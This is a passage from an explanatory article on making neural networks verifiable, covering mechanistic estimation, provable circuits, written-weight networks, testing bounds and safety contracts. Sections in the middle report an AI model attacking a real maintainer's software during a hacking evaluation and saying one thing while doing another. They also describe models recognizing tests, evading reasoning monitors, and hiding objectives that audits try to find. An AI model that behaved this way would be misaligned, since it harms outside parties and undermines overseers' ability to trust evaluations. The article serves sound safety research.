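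Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that for a fixed depth and a sufficiently small error target, the method needs about n times less computation than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, which do not include ReLU. They tested ReLU networks with 256 units per layer. On networks with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same amount of arithmetic. With four layers they had 10 to 100 times less, and with eight they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Depth is therefore a problem here too, although a wider network can compensate for it. ARC's plain-language account, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, adds that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimized the code.

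Such an estimate can easily go wrong. The method includes two corrections, one of which handles statistics that involve the same unit more than once. In one experiment, the team left out both corrections, and the error no longer shrank as the network got wider. The team had used mathematical analysis to discover that the corrections were needed. On a network too complicated to analyze, a missing correction of this kind could go unnoticed.

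*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes similar estimators that ARC has built for other random problems, including estimating how many assignments satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. ARC also runs a public contest with the company AIcrowd, in which entrants estimate networks' outputs from their weights.

### Trained networks

The 2026 method has no guarantees for trained networks, which are the kind a contract would concern. Training can make specific high-order relationships among units important, and the method discards most of these. ARC compares its result for untrained networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the explanation after each training step. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final layer is trained. But *A Mike's-Eye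 View of ARC's Research* says that ARC's researchers don't yet fully understand a single nontrivial case of learned structure.

ARC wants to follow training because the finished weights may not be enough to explain a network. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no one can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying them afterward would be hopeless, but a record of training might still contain the explanation. Engineers would then need to get that record from the supplier along with the network.

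An explanation built this way would also need to cover dangerous behavior that doesn't affect the network's performance. A comment in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that training puts a network's limited capacity into whatever improves its performance. The explanation would need to use some of its own capacity on the dangerous behavior, but not on everything else that doesn't affect performance.

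In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes its plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behavior isn't much harder than training the network, which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he expects a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

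## Is it easier to build a network that meets a specification?

A designer can avoid having to explain a finished network by building one from parts that a solver can handle, or by writing the weights directly instead of training them. Both approaches make proofs easier, but the designer gives up accuracy, uses more computation or is limited to simpler tasks.

### Replacing the parts that solvers struggle with

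Somani tried the first approach on transformers, whose attention, softmax and normalization are hard for a verifier to encode.

Sparsemax replaces softmax. It subtracts the same amount from every attention score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the weights sum to one. For scores of 1, 0.5 and −1, the amount is 0.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Softmax would give about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Once a solver has determined which weights are zero, sparsemax involves only linear arithmetic.

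A leaky ReLU replaces GELU, the smooth function GPT-2 applies inside its MLPs. The leaky ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant, so its graph is two straight lines.

Normalization was harder to replace. Somani first designed a piecewise-linear substitute called BandNorm, then found that removing normalization altogether was better. Over 5,000 extra training steps, each of the model's 25 normalizations gradually changed from dividing by a standard deviation that depends on the input to dividing by a fixed number. The next layer's weights can absorb that number, so the normalization no longer needs to be encoded.

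Somani measured the cost on models the size of the smallest GPT-2:

| Design | Loss on web text |
|---|---|
| Standard | 3.134 |
| Sparsemax and leaky ReLU | 3.197 |
| BandNorm only | 3.318 |
| Sparsemax, leaky ReLU, no normalization | 3.206 |

A lower loss means better predictions. Even with the extra training, the last design's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) is about 7 percent higher than the standard model's.

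### Four properties of a circuit

Somani's specification concerns a circuit C, a short reference program P and a declared list of prompts D. Given a prompt x, C(x) is the circuit's choice between two candidate tokens, such as a single and a double quotation mark.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Agreement | C(x) = P(x) for every x in D |
| Invariance | C(x) = C(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in a way declared irrelevant |
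| Edge necessity | For each edge, deleting it changes the choice on at least one x in D |
| Robustness | The choice stays the same if every final activation moves by up to ε |

If the network agrees with the reference program, and the program ignores the irrelevant difference, then the network is invariant to that difference too. Edge necessity is a form of local minimality, so a smaller circuit might still exist even if every edge in this one is necessary.

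Without a final normalization, robustness can be calculated with a formula. Suppose the right mark leads by a margin m, and the lead changes by wᵢ for each unit of change in final activation i. Changing every activation by up to ε reduces the lead by at most ε∑|wᵢ|, so the choice is safe for any ε below m/∑|wᵢ|. With weights of 3 and −2 and a margin of 0.1, that limit is 0.1/5, or 0.02.

Somani first verified all four properties directly on a transformer with about 8,000 parameters. Its two tasks, each with 128 possible inputs, were closing a quotation with the right mark and closing a bracket with the right type. The circuits had three and six edges. This model used BandNorm, and the success was partly luck. When Somani retrained the same design, the verifier found no violations but couldn't determine whether the model was robust for half the inputs on either task. Without normalization,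 the proofs succeeded.

### Building the circuit at GPT-2 scale

On the larger model, Somani first looked for existing circuits, choosing each on one set of prompts and testing it once on a new set. The first bracket circuit was right on 247 of 256 new prompts. A second, chosen using more prompts, was right on 255 of 256. A third circuit was right on all 512, but only by keeping all 144 of the model's attention heads. The best quote circuit had 17 edges and missed one prompt in 512. Both tasks require the model to find the opening symbol and match its type, so the difference between the circuits probably reflects how this model distributes the computation rather than how hard the tasks are.

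Somani therefore stopped looking for a general circuit and built one for the fixed list of 1,280 prompts from the third attempt. The quote circuit had two attention heads, and a short program replaced each head's attention pattern. Each program uses the tokens' identities and positions to set the pattern, so there are no query-key products to encode. The pattern is fixed for any one prompt, so the only arithmetic left is linear arithmetic on the copied values.

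Somani then retrained the model to work with the programs. Two attempts of 10,000 steps didn't reach exact agreement. A longer effort did, but deleting both programs afterward changed none of the full model's choices, so the model was getting the answers another way.

This other route existed before retraining. In the original model, deleting both heads still left 1,256 of the 1,280 choices correct, and retraining had only fixed the remaining 24. In the final version, Somani froze every weight except the ones the program heads use to read and write information. Without the program heads, the rest of the model is bit-for-bit what it was before this training, so the training can't create a new bypass.

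One of the two programs was unnecessary. The final circuit has three edges, running from the token embeddings to the first MLP, then to one program head, then to the output. All four properties hold on the 1,280 prompts. Checking them took 67 seconds, whereas an earlier encoding needed about eight minutes to set up a single prompt. The finished model's perplexity is 25.6, compared with 23.0 for the standard design.

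### How much does the proof add?

The proof concerns a modified model, so it doesn't describe how the original closes quotations. It also doesn't fully describe how the modified model closes them, because the old backup route is still there. The full model gives the right answer on all 1,280 prompts, but Somani established that by running it rather than by proof. Only one of the two tasks reached this stage.

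Somani acknowledges that anyone could check agreement by running the circuit on the list and comparing the answers, and argues that verification adds more for edge necessity and robustness. On a finite list, though, one can also check edge necessity by running the circuit again with each edge deleted. Exact arithmetic only rules out rounding errors in these comparisons.

The robustness proof goes beyond testing because it covers infinitely many activation vectors. The proved bound of 0.01 is about a thirtieth of the typical spread of activations near the output. But it applies to changes in the circuit's last layer, which needn't correspond to rewordings of the prompt. The formula for robustness is also so simple that the solver did almost no work. The result is mostly due to the design, which reduced a hard search to arithmetic.

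### Sparse weights and training for tight bounds

Somani installed a mechanism by hand. Other designers change the training so that the whole network comes out easier to analyze.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. One complete circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It uses the same general plan as Somani's, with an early MLP that detects the quotation mark and a later head that copies its type. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that researchers could explain a substantial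 fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in dense models.

A readable circuit can suggest a precondition. In one model, the circuit that decides how to close a nested list averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, then checks whether the average is high enough. A long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Gao and colleagues confirmed this on the full model, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. An engineer could make a maximum list length the precondition, although finding the right limit would take testing or a proof.

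Gao and colleagues supported their circuits with ablations, not proofs. Somani took two circuits derived from their work, trained a small ReLU network to imitate each, and used a solver to check whether a proposed program matched the imitation. The bracket program matched on every input in a bounded set of abstract inputs. The quote program had matched every example used to select it, but the solver found a three-symbol input (a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks) on which the circuit output a single quotation mark and the program output a double one.

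Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match frontier models, and they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Certified training makes proofs easier without making the network readable. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1. One network outputs x, and another computes 10x and 9x separately, then subtracts 9x from 10x. Both compute the same function, but interval bounds give ±1 for the first and ±19 for the second. Certified training calculates such bounds for inputs near each training image and penalizes the network when the bounds allow a wrong label. This pushes the network toward weights for which these easily computed bounds are tight.

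The cost is accuracy on ordinary images. Ladner and colleagues list these results for some of the best current models:

| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Correct on ordinary images | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Classifiers trained in the ordinary way label well over 90 percent of images correctly on CIFAR-10, which has only ten kinds of object. But a classifier protected against a brightness change of 8/255, which is barely visible, mislabels more than four images in ten.

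*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that progress on the larger change has stalled. With careful tuning, the original interval method proved 35.4 percent of images robust, while a much newer method proved 35.3 percent but was more accurate on ordinary images. Both figures measure only local robustness. The paper also found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images, which inflates reported results.

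### Searching for a program instead

A designer can also give up the network and search for a program of the kind a transformer could learn. C-RASP is a small language for such programs, which work by counting symbols. This one recognizes balanced brackets:

```
opened = number of "[" so far
closed = number of "]" so far
bad    = closed > opened
accept = (no bad position so far) and (opened = closed)
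```

The string "[]][" has two brackets of each kind, but the third symbol makes closed larger than opened, so the program rejects it.

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) translates C-RASP into Lustre, a language for embedded control software that already has good verification tools. These tools can prove a property for strings of every length, which Somani's list of prompts could not do. No method can settle every such question, so Jiang and colleagues set a time limit of 300 seconds.

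A search makes small random edits to programs and favors shorter programs that fit more of the examples. A verifier compares each candidate with a specification. If it finds a string on which the candidate is wrong, that string joins the examples and the search continues.

The method succeeded on 15 of 18 languages when the specification was a complete program and the goal was a smaller equivalent. It succeeded on 11 of 18 when it had only labeled examples and a partial specification (a rule that every accepted string must satisfy). The second task is closer to writing software under a contract, because the examples fill in what the contract doesn't specify.

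The search can also do better than training. For strings of a's and b's that form at most four alternating blocks, it took nine seconds to find a program that fits all the examples. A transformer trained for 17 minutes reached 66 percent accuracy at the lengths it was trained on and 50 percent on longer strings. But C-RASP can't express some simple rules, such as whether the number of a's is even. For that rule, the best program fitted only 83 percent of the training examples. Jiang and colleagues also don't extract the programs from trained transformers, so the proofs apply only to the programs, not to networks that do the same job.

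### Networks written from a specification

Language models can now write a network's weights without any training. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, gave Claude plain-language specifications, and it wrote short Python programs that set every weight. They then tried to prove that the networks were exactly right. Of 15 networks, 12 passed, one of them after a correction. Another calculates income tax to within $1.90, and the last two have tasks with no exact answer. This selection also shows how the same architectures did when trained on examples:

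| Network | Weights | Proved correct for | Proof time | Trained instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card-number checksum | 31,298 | all 10¹⁶ numbers | 0.1 s | about 50% (chance) |
| Internet routing table | 1,320 | all 2³² addresses | 23 s | 98% |
| Sudoku checker | 177,878 | all 9⁸¹ filled grids | under 1 s | 100% |
| Chess check detector | 194,618 | boards that meet basic rules | 63 s | 89% |

The comparison is uneven, because the writer had read the rule and the trained network had to learn it from examples. But it shows that when an exact rule exists, a checkable network doesn't have to be less accurate.

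The proofs are fast because the writer chose a simple structure. The checksum adds a value between 0 and 9 for each of 16 digits, so the total is between 0 and 144. The network's hidden units depend only on that total, so a proof can cover 145 cases instead of 10¹⁶ numbers.

These proofs also apply to the program that actually runs. If the weights and inputs are whole numbers, and the absolute values of the terms in each sum add up to at most 16,777,216, then 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gives the exact sum regardless of the order in which the terms are added. A similar argument covers simple binary fractions. The guarantee fails if the hardware switches to a less precise format.

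One of the networks even has an invariant like the one in the braking loop. It finds the shortest distance from a starting point to every other point in a graph, a set of points joined by edges with lengths from 1 to 5. After t rounds, the number stored at each point is

max(0, 4096 − d),

where d is the shortest distance using at most t edges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked the update rule on all 17 million relevant pairs of integers. As in the loop, checking a single round is enough, so the proof covers graphs of any size. It also gives the precondition: the answer is right for distances up to 4,096 and stays at 4,096 beyond that. The network had passed every test on graphs with up to 200 points, which had not revealed this limit.

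A second experiment used 30 new specifications with randomly generated details. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that 25 of Claude's first submissions were exact. The other five, all for tax schedules, were off by at most 11 cents at every whole dollar tested. A smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, passed 23 of the 30 under the same rules. It passed 25 when it had more time to reason and could run its code.

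### When is a checkable network worth building?

The written networks are essentially ordinary programs stored as weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that the program is simpler when a rule is used on its own. Their method needs an exact specification, which rules out tasks such as detecting pedestrians. They have not certified a transformer.

A written network makes more sense on a chip that runs only neural networks, or inside a model that combines exact and learned parts. So far, exact and learned parts have been difficult to combine. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) describes written networks that play simple games, but they lost most of their success after a single standard training update. *WeightBench* (2026) found that language models can write small control networks but lack the precision to repair larger models without damaging them. *Weight-Space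 Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) uses the verifier during the writing, so that a language model can repair a faulty control network using the verifier's feedback.

Somani's frozen model suggests another way to combine the two, because training could adjust the weights around the installed program without changing its attention rule. An emergency-braking system could have an exact module for calculating stopping distance alongside a learned detector. A verifier could check that module against its formula, but it would have no such formula for the detector.

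## What does partial knowledge of a mechanism add to testing?

For a learned component such as a pedestrian detector, most of the evidence has to come from tests. A partial explanation of how the component works could let engineers conclude more from the same number of tests, depending on what they use the explanation for and how well they can support it.

### How much clean tests can show

If a component fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests drawn from ordinary use is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This chance falls to 5 percent when pn = ln 20, which is about 3. A component with a failure rate above 3/n would therefore probably have failed at least one test, and 3/n is the 95 percent upper bound on the rate. After 3,000 tests without a failure, engineers can rule out rates above about 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence.

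Civil aviation often requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. The requirement is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They also show that, for someone with no prior opinion about a system, a system that has run for t hours without a failure has even odds of running for another t hours without one.

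Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a failure rate limit of one in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, the average wait for a failure is over 1.1 million years, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Fixing faults as they appear is also too slow. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98 percent to under 0.1 percent as programmers removed the first six faults. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to meet the limit, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

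Both papers also examine whether knowledge of a program's structure avoids the problem. One proposal was to have separate teams write two versions of the same program, so that one could still work when the other failed. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But experiments showed that separately written versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If even 1 in 100 of the first version's failures coincides with a failure of the second, the joint rate is once in 10 million hours, which is 1,000 times worse. Measuring the overlap would take as much testing as before. An assumption about structure, such as independence, can save a great deal of testing, but only if it is shown to hold.

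With today's faster computers, a team that ran 10,000 simulated copies at 100 times real speed could finish 3 billion hours of testing in about four months. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) accepts that simulation allows far longer tests, but points out that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulator and the code that judges the results are trustworthy.

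The 3/n bound also assumes that the tests resemble actual use. A detector could pass 3 million daytime tests, then fail on the first dark street. An engineer can overload a bridge and infer that it will hold under normal traffic, but Littlewood and Strigini observe that software usually has no such scale of stress. It fails on specific combinations of events that are hard to guess.

### Models that recognize a test

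Some language models can distinguish a test from real use at least some of the time. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model tried to insert malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its own earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every run, even after 16 edits, so its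 answers were a poor test of its conduct. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results. A newer Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, never attacked, but they think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that it might be in an alignment test. They recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated, though good behavior in that setting is weaker evidence.

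The problem seems to be growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for OpenAI's latest models. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. More realistic tests can help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) describes test sessions that the models under study couldn't reliably tell from real deployment data, though those models were older than the ones in the October investigation.

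A model may recognize a test without writing anything about it, and internal access offers another way to detect this. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator used interpretability tools and a judge scored each transcript. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the internal readouts linked test recognition to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behavior.

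The size of that effect matters for the 3/n bound. Suppose a model recognizes a random 43 percent of 10,000 tests and always behaves well on those. Only the other 5,700 tests count, so the bound rises from 3/10,000 to 3/5,700, which engineers could tolerate. But if the model recognizes nearly every test of a dangerous request and few of the others, almost none of the dangerous-request tests count, and running more of them won't help.

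### Choosing better tests

Programmers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests run. This is nearly useless for a neural network, because a single image runs almost every line. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of units that at least one test turns on. It is easy to calculate but ignores which units are on together. A handful of inputs might turn on each of the 300 ReLU units in an ACAS Xu network at least once, but those units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on-or-off states.

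Neuron coverage has also done badly in experiments. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated tests to increase neuron coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, inputs that were less natural, and outputs skewed toward particular classes.

Gopinath and colleagues propose measuring how many of a network's mined rules the tests exercise. Each rule groups inputs that the network treats alike, so a rule that no test image fits points to a kind of input the testers have missed. They also use the rules to label new images automatically. Those labels need an independent check, since a rule mined from a network can reproduce the network's mistakes.

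A specific explanation can be more useful than any coverage score. For example, Gao and colleagues used their circuit for closing nested lists to predict errors on long lists, and then found them. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 ordinary inputs contains a list long enough to cause the error. Random testing would need about 30,000 inputs for a 95 percent chance of including one, but a tester who had the explanation could write one directly.

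An explanation used in this way doesn't have to be correct, because a wrong one only wastes a few tests. The risk arises when engineers use an explanation to justify leaving tests out.

### Finding the wrong cue

Tests can miss that a model relies on the wrong cue, such as the anglers' fingers in photos of fish. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe a similar case in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. An image classifier of an older design than neural networks recognized horses partly by a source tag that appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in a standard collection. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the accuracy score did not reveal this. Heat maps of the pixels that contributed most to each decision highlighted the tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labeled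 the car a horse.

That success may not be typical. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on cues they had planted, then tried three kinds of explanation method, including heat maps. The methods were ineffective when the user didn't already know which cue to look for, especially when the cue was something like a blurred background. Some heat-map methods also suggested that the network relied on cues it didn't use.

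Once researchers suspect that a network relies on a cue, they can test this without access to its internals by adding or removing the cue and seeing whether the output changes, as with the car. Interpretability is most valuable for suggesting which cue to test, but Adebayo and colleagues found it weakest at this.

### Planted aims and audits

A model that conceals an aim is a harder problem. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one team trains a hidden behavior into a model and other teams try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated graders used to train language models. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the aim, while a fourth team that could only send prompts did not.

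The game can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data, although its result is sometimes taken as a success for interpretability. Searching the training data for odd material requires no theory of how the network works. The game also involved only four teams and one model, which is very little evidence.

*AuditBench* (2026) is a larger comparison, with 56 models, 14 hidden behaviors and AI agents as the auditors. Black-box tools, which question the model in a structured way without looking inside, were the most effective overall. White-box tools, which read the internals, helped on some models, but their raw output was too long and noisy for the agents, so the researchers had to filter it in several stages. The benchmark may therefore understate what a better white-box tool could do, but for now its results don't support starting an audit with one.

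The outcome also depends on how the researchers planted the behavior. In *AuditBench*, results from one training method often didn't carry over to another. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures a tool by how much better an AI agent predicts a model's behavior with it than without it. It cautions that a benefit measured on planted behaviors may not transfer to behaviors that arise naturally, which are the ones an engineer would worry about in a braking system.

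The same doubt applies to lie detection. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained probes to detect deception in language models with up to 72 billion parameters. Most of the benefit of internal access came from the last hidden layer. Access to hidden layers didn't seem to improve performance on kinds of deception absent from the training data, plausibly because the extra information let the probes specialize in the examples they had seen. The value of minimal access also varied substantially between models, so an access requirement based on one model may be wrong for another.

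Despite these results, internal access can still be useful. If two mechanisms produce identical outputs, no amount of black-box testing can tell them apart, as He and colleagues showed for a pair of small networks. Partial access can also leave mechanisms indistinguishable. He and colleagues studied a network of four noisy units with one unit left unrecorded. Mechanisms with integrated information (a measure of how strongly the parts of a system depend on one another) anywhere from 0 to 1.13 bits produced exactly the same recordings, so more data couldn't narrow the range. In a similar network with two hidden units, setting one of them once distinguished two mechanisms that had looked identical. When auditors can't settle a question, a new kind of access may help more than a larger sample.

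### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose one input in a million shows a person lying on the road, and a detector misses half of them. The overall failure rate is 1 in 2 million, so random testing takes about 2 million inputs to find one failure. If the engineers already suspect such scenes, they can test 1,000 of them, see about 500 failures, and multiply the miss rate of 0.5 by the scenes' frequency of one in a million to get the overall rate. This method, called importance sampling, tests unusual inputs more often than they occur and then weights the results to correct for it.

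The calculation needs a reliable figure for how common the scenes are, and it covers only the failures that the engineers thought to look for. If the detector fails just as often on people carrying umbrellas, the estimate will be far too low, and the 1,000 tests won't show the error.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to find such inputs automatically. They asked how often small transformers, with one to four layers, would output a particular token on random text. They ran each model about 4 billion times to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these outputs even once.

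One family of methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the rare output more likely. The other fitted a simple distribution to the model's activations and extrapolated to values that never appeared in the sample. Both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation. Importance sampling uses the weights to guide its search but doesn't require a human-readable explanation. ARC's later estimators for random networks use more of the networks' structure but have no guarantees for trained networks.

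Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) need even less knowledge of the model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, they calculate the probability that each test prompt produces a harmful output, including prompts for which that output never appears. The highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows, and they extrapolated this trend to predict behavior across up to 1,000 times as many prompts. Their method is a strong alternative to a mechanistic estimate, but it assumes that later prompts resemble the test prompts, so it could miss a rare trigger of a completely different kind.

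### Sixteen tests instead of a million

An explanation saves the most testing when it shows that a component ignores most of its inputs. Suppose a network reads 20 yes-or-no signals in a car, such as whether a door is open, and decides whether to release the parking brake. Each test on the real hardware takes ten seconds, so testing all 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations would take about four months. If the explanation shows that the decision depends on only four of the signals, 16 tests are enough and take less than three minutes.

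Suppose the explanation missed a second path, which releases the brake whenever the other 16 signals form one particular pattern. If the engineers leave those signals at their usual settings, all 16 tests pass. Running 1,000 tests with the other signals set at random would have only about a 1.5 percent chance of catching the fault, because each test has a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing the pattern. To rule out every such path, the engineers would have to test the full million combinations.

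The argument therefore depends on how the engineers justify the claim that the other signals don't matter. They could change those signals at random and check that the decision stays the same. If it never changes in n trials, the usual bound applies, so the signals matter in at most about 3/n of cases. The limit on testing still applies, even though the engineers have described the mechanism. Finding a circuit that reproduces the decisions doesn't prove the claim either, because a network can contain backup paths.

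The weights can give a better justification. If every weight leading out of the other 16 signals is zero, nothing later in the network depends on them, and the 16 tests cover everything. Trained networks rarely have such zeros, but a weaker fact can still help. Suppose the network releases the brake when a score is above zero, and a verifier proves that changing the other 16 signals never moves the score by more than 0.3.

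| Result of the 16 tests | Cases | Further tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score more than 0.3 from zero | 14 | none |
| Score within 0.3 of zero | 2 | 2 × 65,536 = 131,072 |

The remaining tests take about 15 days instead of four months. Nobody knows what the other signals do, so the explanation is incomplete, but the proof puts an upper limit on their effect. The proof also covers second paths that no one has found, which a description of the main path can't do.

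### Putting a number on an uncertain explanation

Engineers will often have an explanation they believe but can't prove. Littlewood and Strigini argue in their 2011 article that good development practice is evidence that a program has no faults at all, which is different from evidence that its failure rate is below some number. The same distinction is useful for explanations.

Suppose the engineers have confidence c that their explanation is right and that, if so, the component never fails. If the explanation is wrong, the component fails on an unknown share p of inputs, and it passes n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would probably have shown up in the tests, while a small p does little harm. The worst value lies in between, at about 1/n. Bayes' rule then limits the chance that the next input fails to

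(1 − c)/(c × e × n),

where e is about 2.718. After 3,000 clean tests, this gives:

| Confidence in the explanation | Chance that the next input fails |
|---|---|
| 50% | at most 1 in 8,000 |
| 90% | at most 1 in 73,000 |
| 99% | at most 1 in 800,000 |

With no prior opinion, the 1993 rule gives about 1 in 3,000. So at 99 percent confidence, an unproven explanation has about the same effect as doing 270 times as much testing. This is the best case for partial knowledge, and it would be valuable even for a component that falls far short of the aviation limit.

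The 99 percent is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all k earlier projects. For someone with no prior opinion, the chance that it succeeds again is (k + 1)/(k + 2). To be 99 percent confident in the next explanation of a network, we would therefore need 98 correct explanations in a row from the same method, each confirmed by some other means. Ten in a row would justify about 92 percent confidence. The new network would also have to be similar to the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity even for ordinary software.

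Interpretability has no such record yet for claims that a component never fails. Although He and colleagues certified nearly all of their circuit claims, a typical claim allowed failures in up to a tenth of trials. Two of the rules that Gopinath and colleagues mined from CLIP had perfect precision on the training pictures but did little or no better than guessing on new ones, so their training record would not have justified 99 percent confidence in either rule.

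The formula also assumes that a faulty component fails in tests as often as it fails in use. If a model recognizes tests, it can pass thousands of them even when p is large, so nearly all the confidence has to come from the explanation.

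## How would such a contract be used in a safety-critical system?

A contract for a learned component becomes useful when engineers can combine it with contracts for the camera, the controller and the brakes. Each team can then verify its own part, assuming the other parts meet their guarantees. This method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, leaves assumptions about the outside world that someone still has to check.

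### From the camera to the brakes

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s toward a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second, so it needs 40 meters to stop. A camera takes ten pictures a second, a network estimates the distance to the obstacle from each picture, and a controller decides whether to brake. A routine that calculates the stopping distance returns a value r between 40 and 41 meters.

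| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and network | daylight, clean lens, familiar kind of obstacle | each estimate is within 3 meters of the true distance |
| Controller | estimates within 3 meters, speed and brakes as above, first picture taken more than r meters away | the car stops before the obstacle |

The controller brakes at the first estimate of r + 5 meters or less. Three of those 5 meters allow for the network's error, and the other two allow for the distance the car covers between pictures. (Processing delays would require a larger margin.)

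The proof uses the invariant that the true distance is more than r at every picture until braking starts. This holds at the first picture by assumption. If the controller doesn't brake after a picture, the estimate was above r + 5, so the true distance was above r + 2. The car then travels 2 meters before the next picture, so the distance is still above r. The car therefore has enough room to stop whenever the controller brakes.

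This proof doesn't refer to pixels or weights, so it holds for any network that meets the bound. A looser bound would also be safe if the margin grew to match, but the car would brake too early. With errors of up to 30 meters, it might brake more than 100 meters from the obstacle.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give the general rule. They write ⟨A, M, P⟩ for the claim that any system that contains component M and satisfies A also has property P. If M₁ is the controller and the vehicle, and M₂ is the camera and the network, then

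⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ together imply ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩,

where ∥ means that the two parts run together. In the braking example, the network meets its bound only in daylight, with a clean lens and a familiar obstacle. These conditions therefore replace "true" and become assumptions about the whole system. A light sensor can check for daylight, but no sensor can directly check that an obstacle is of a familiar kind.

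### Perception contracts

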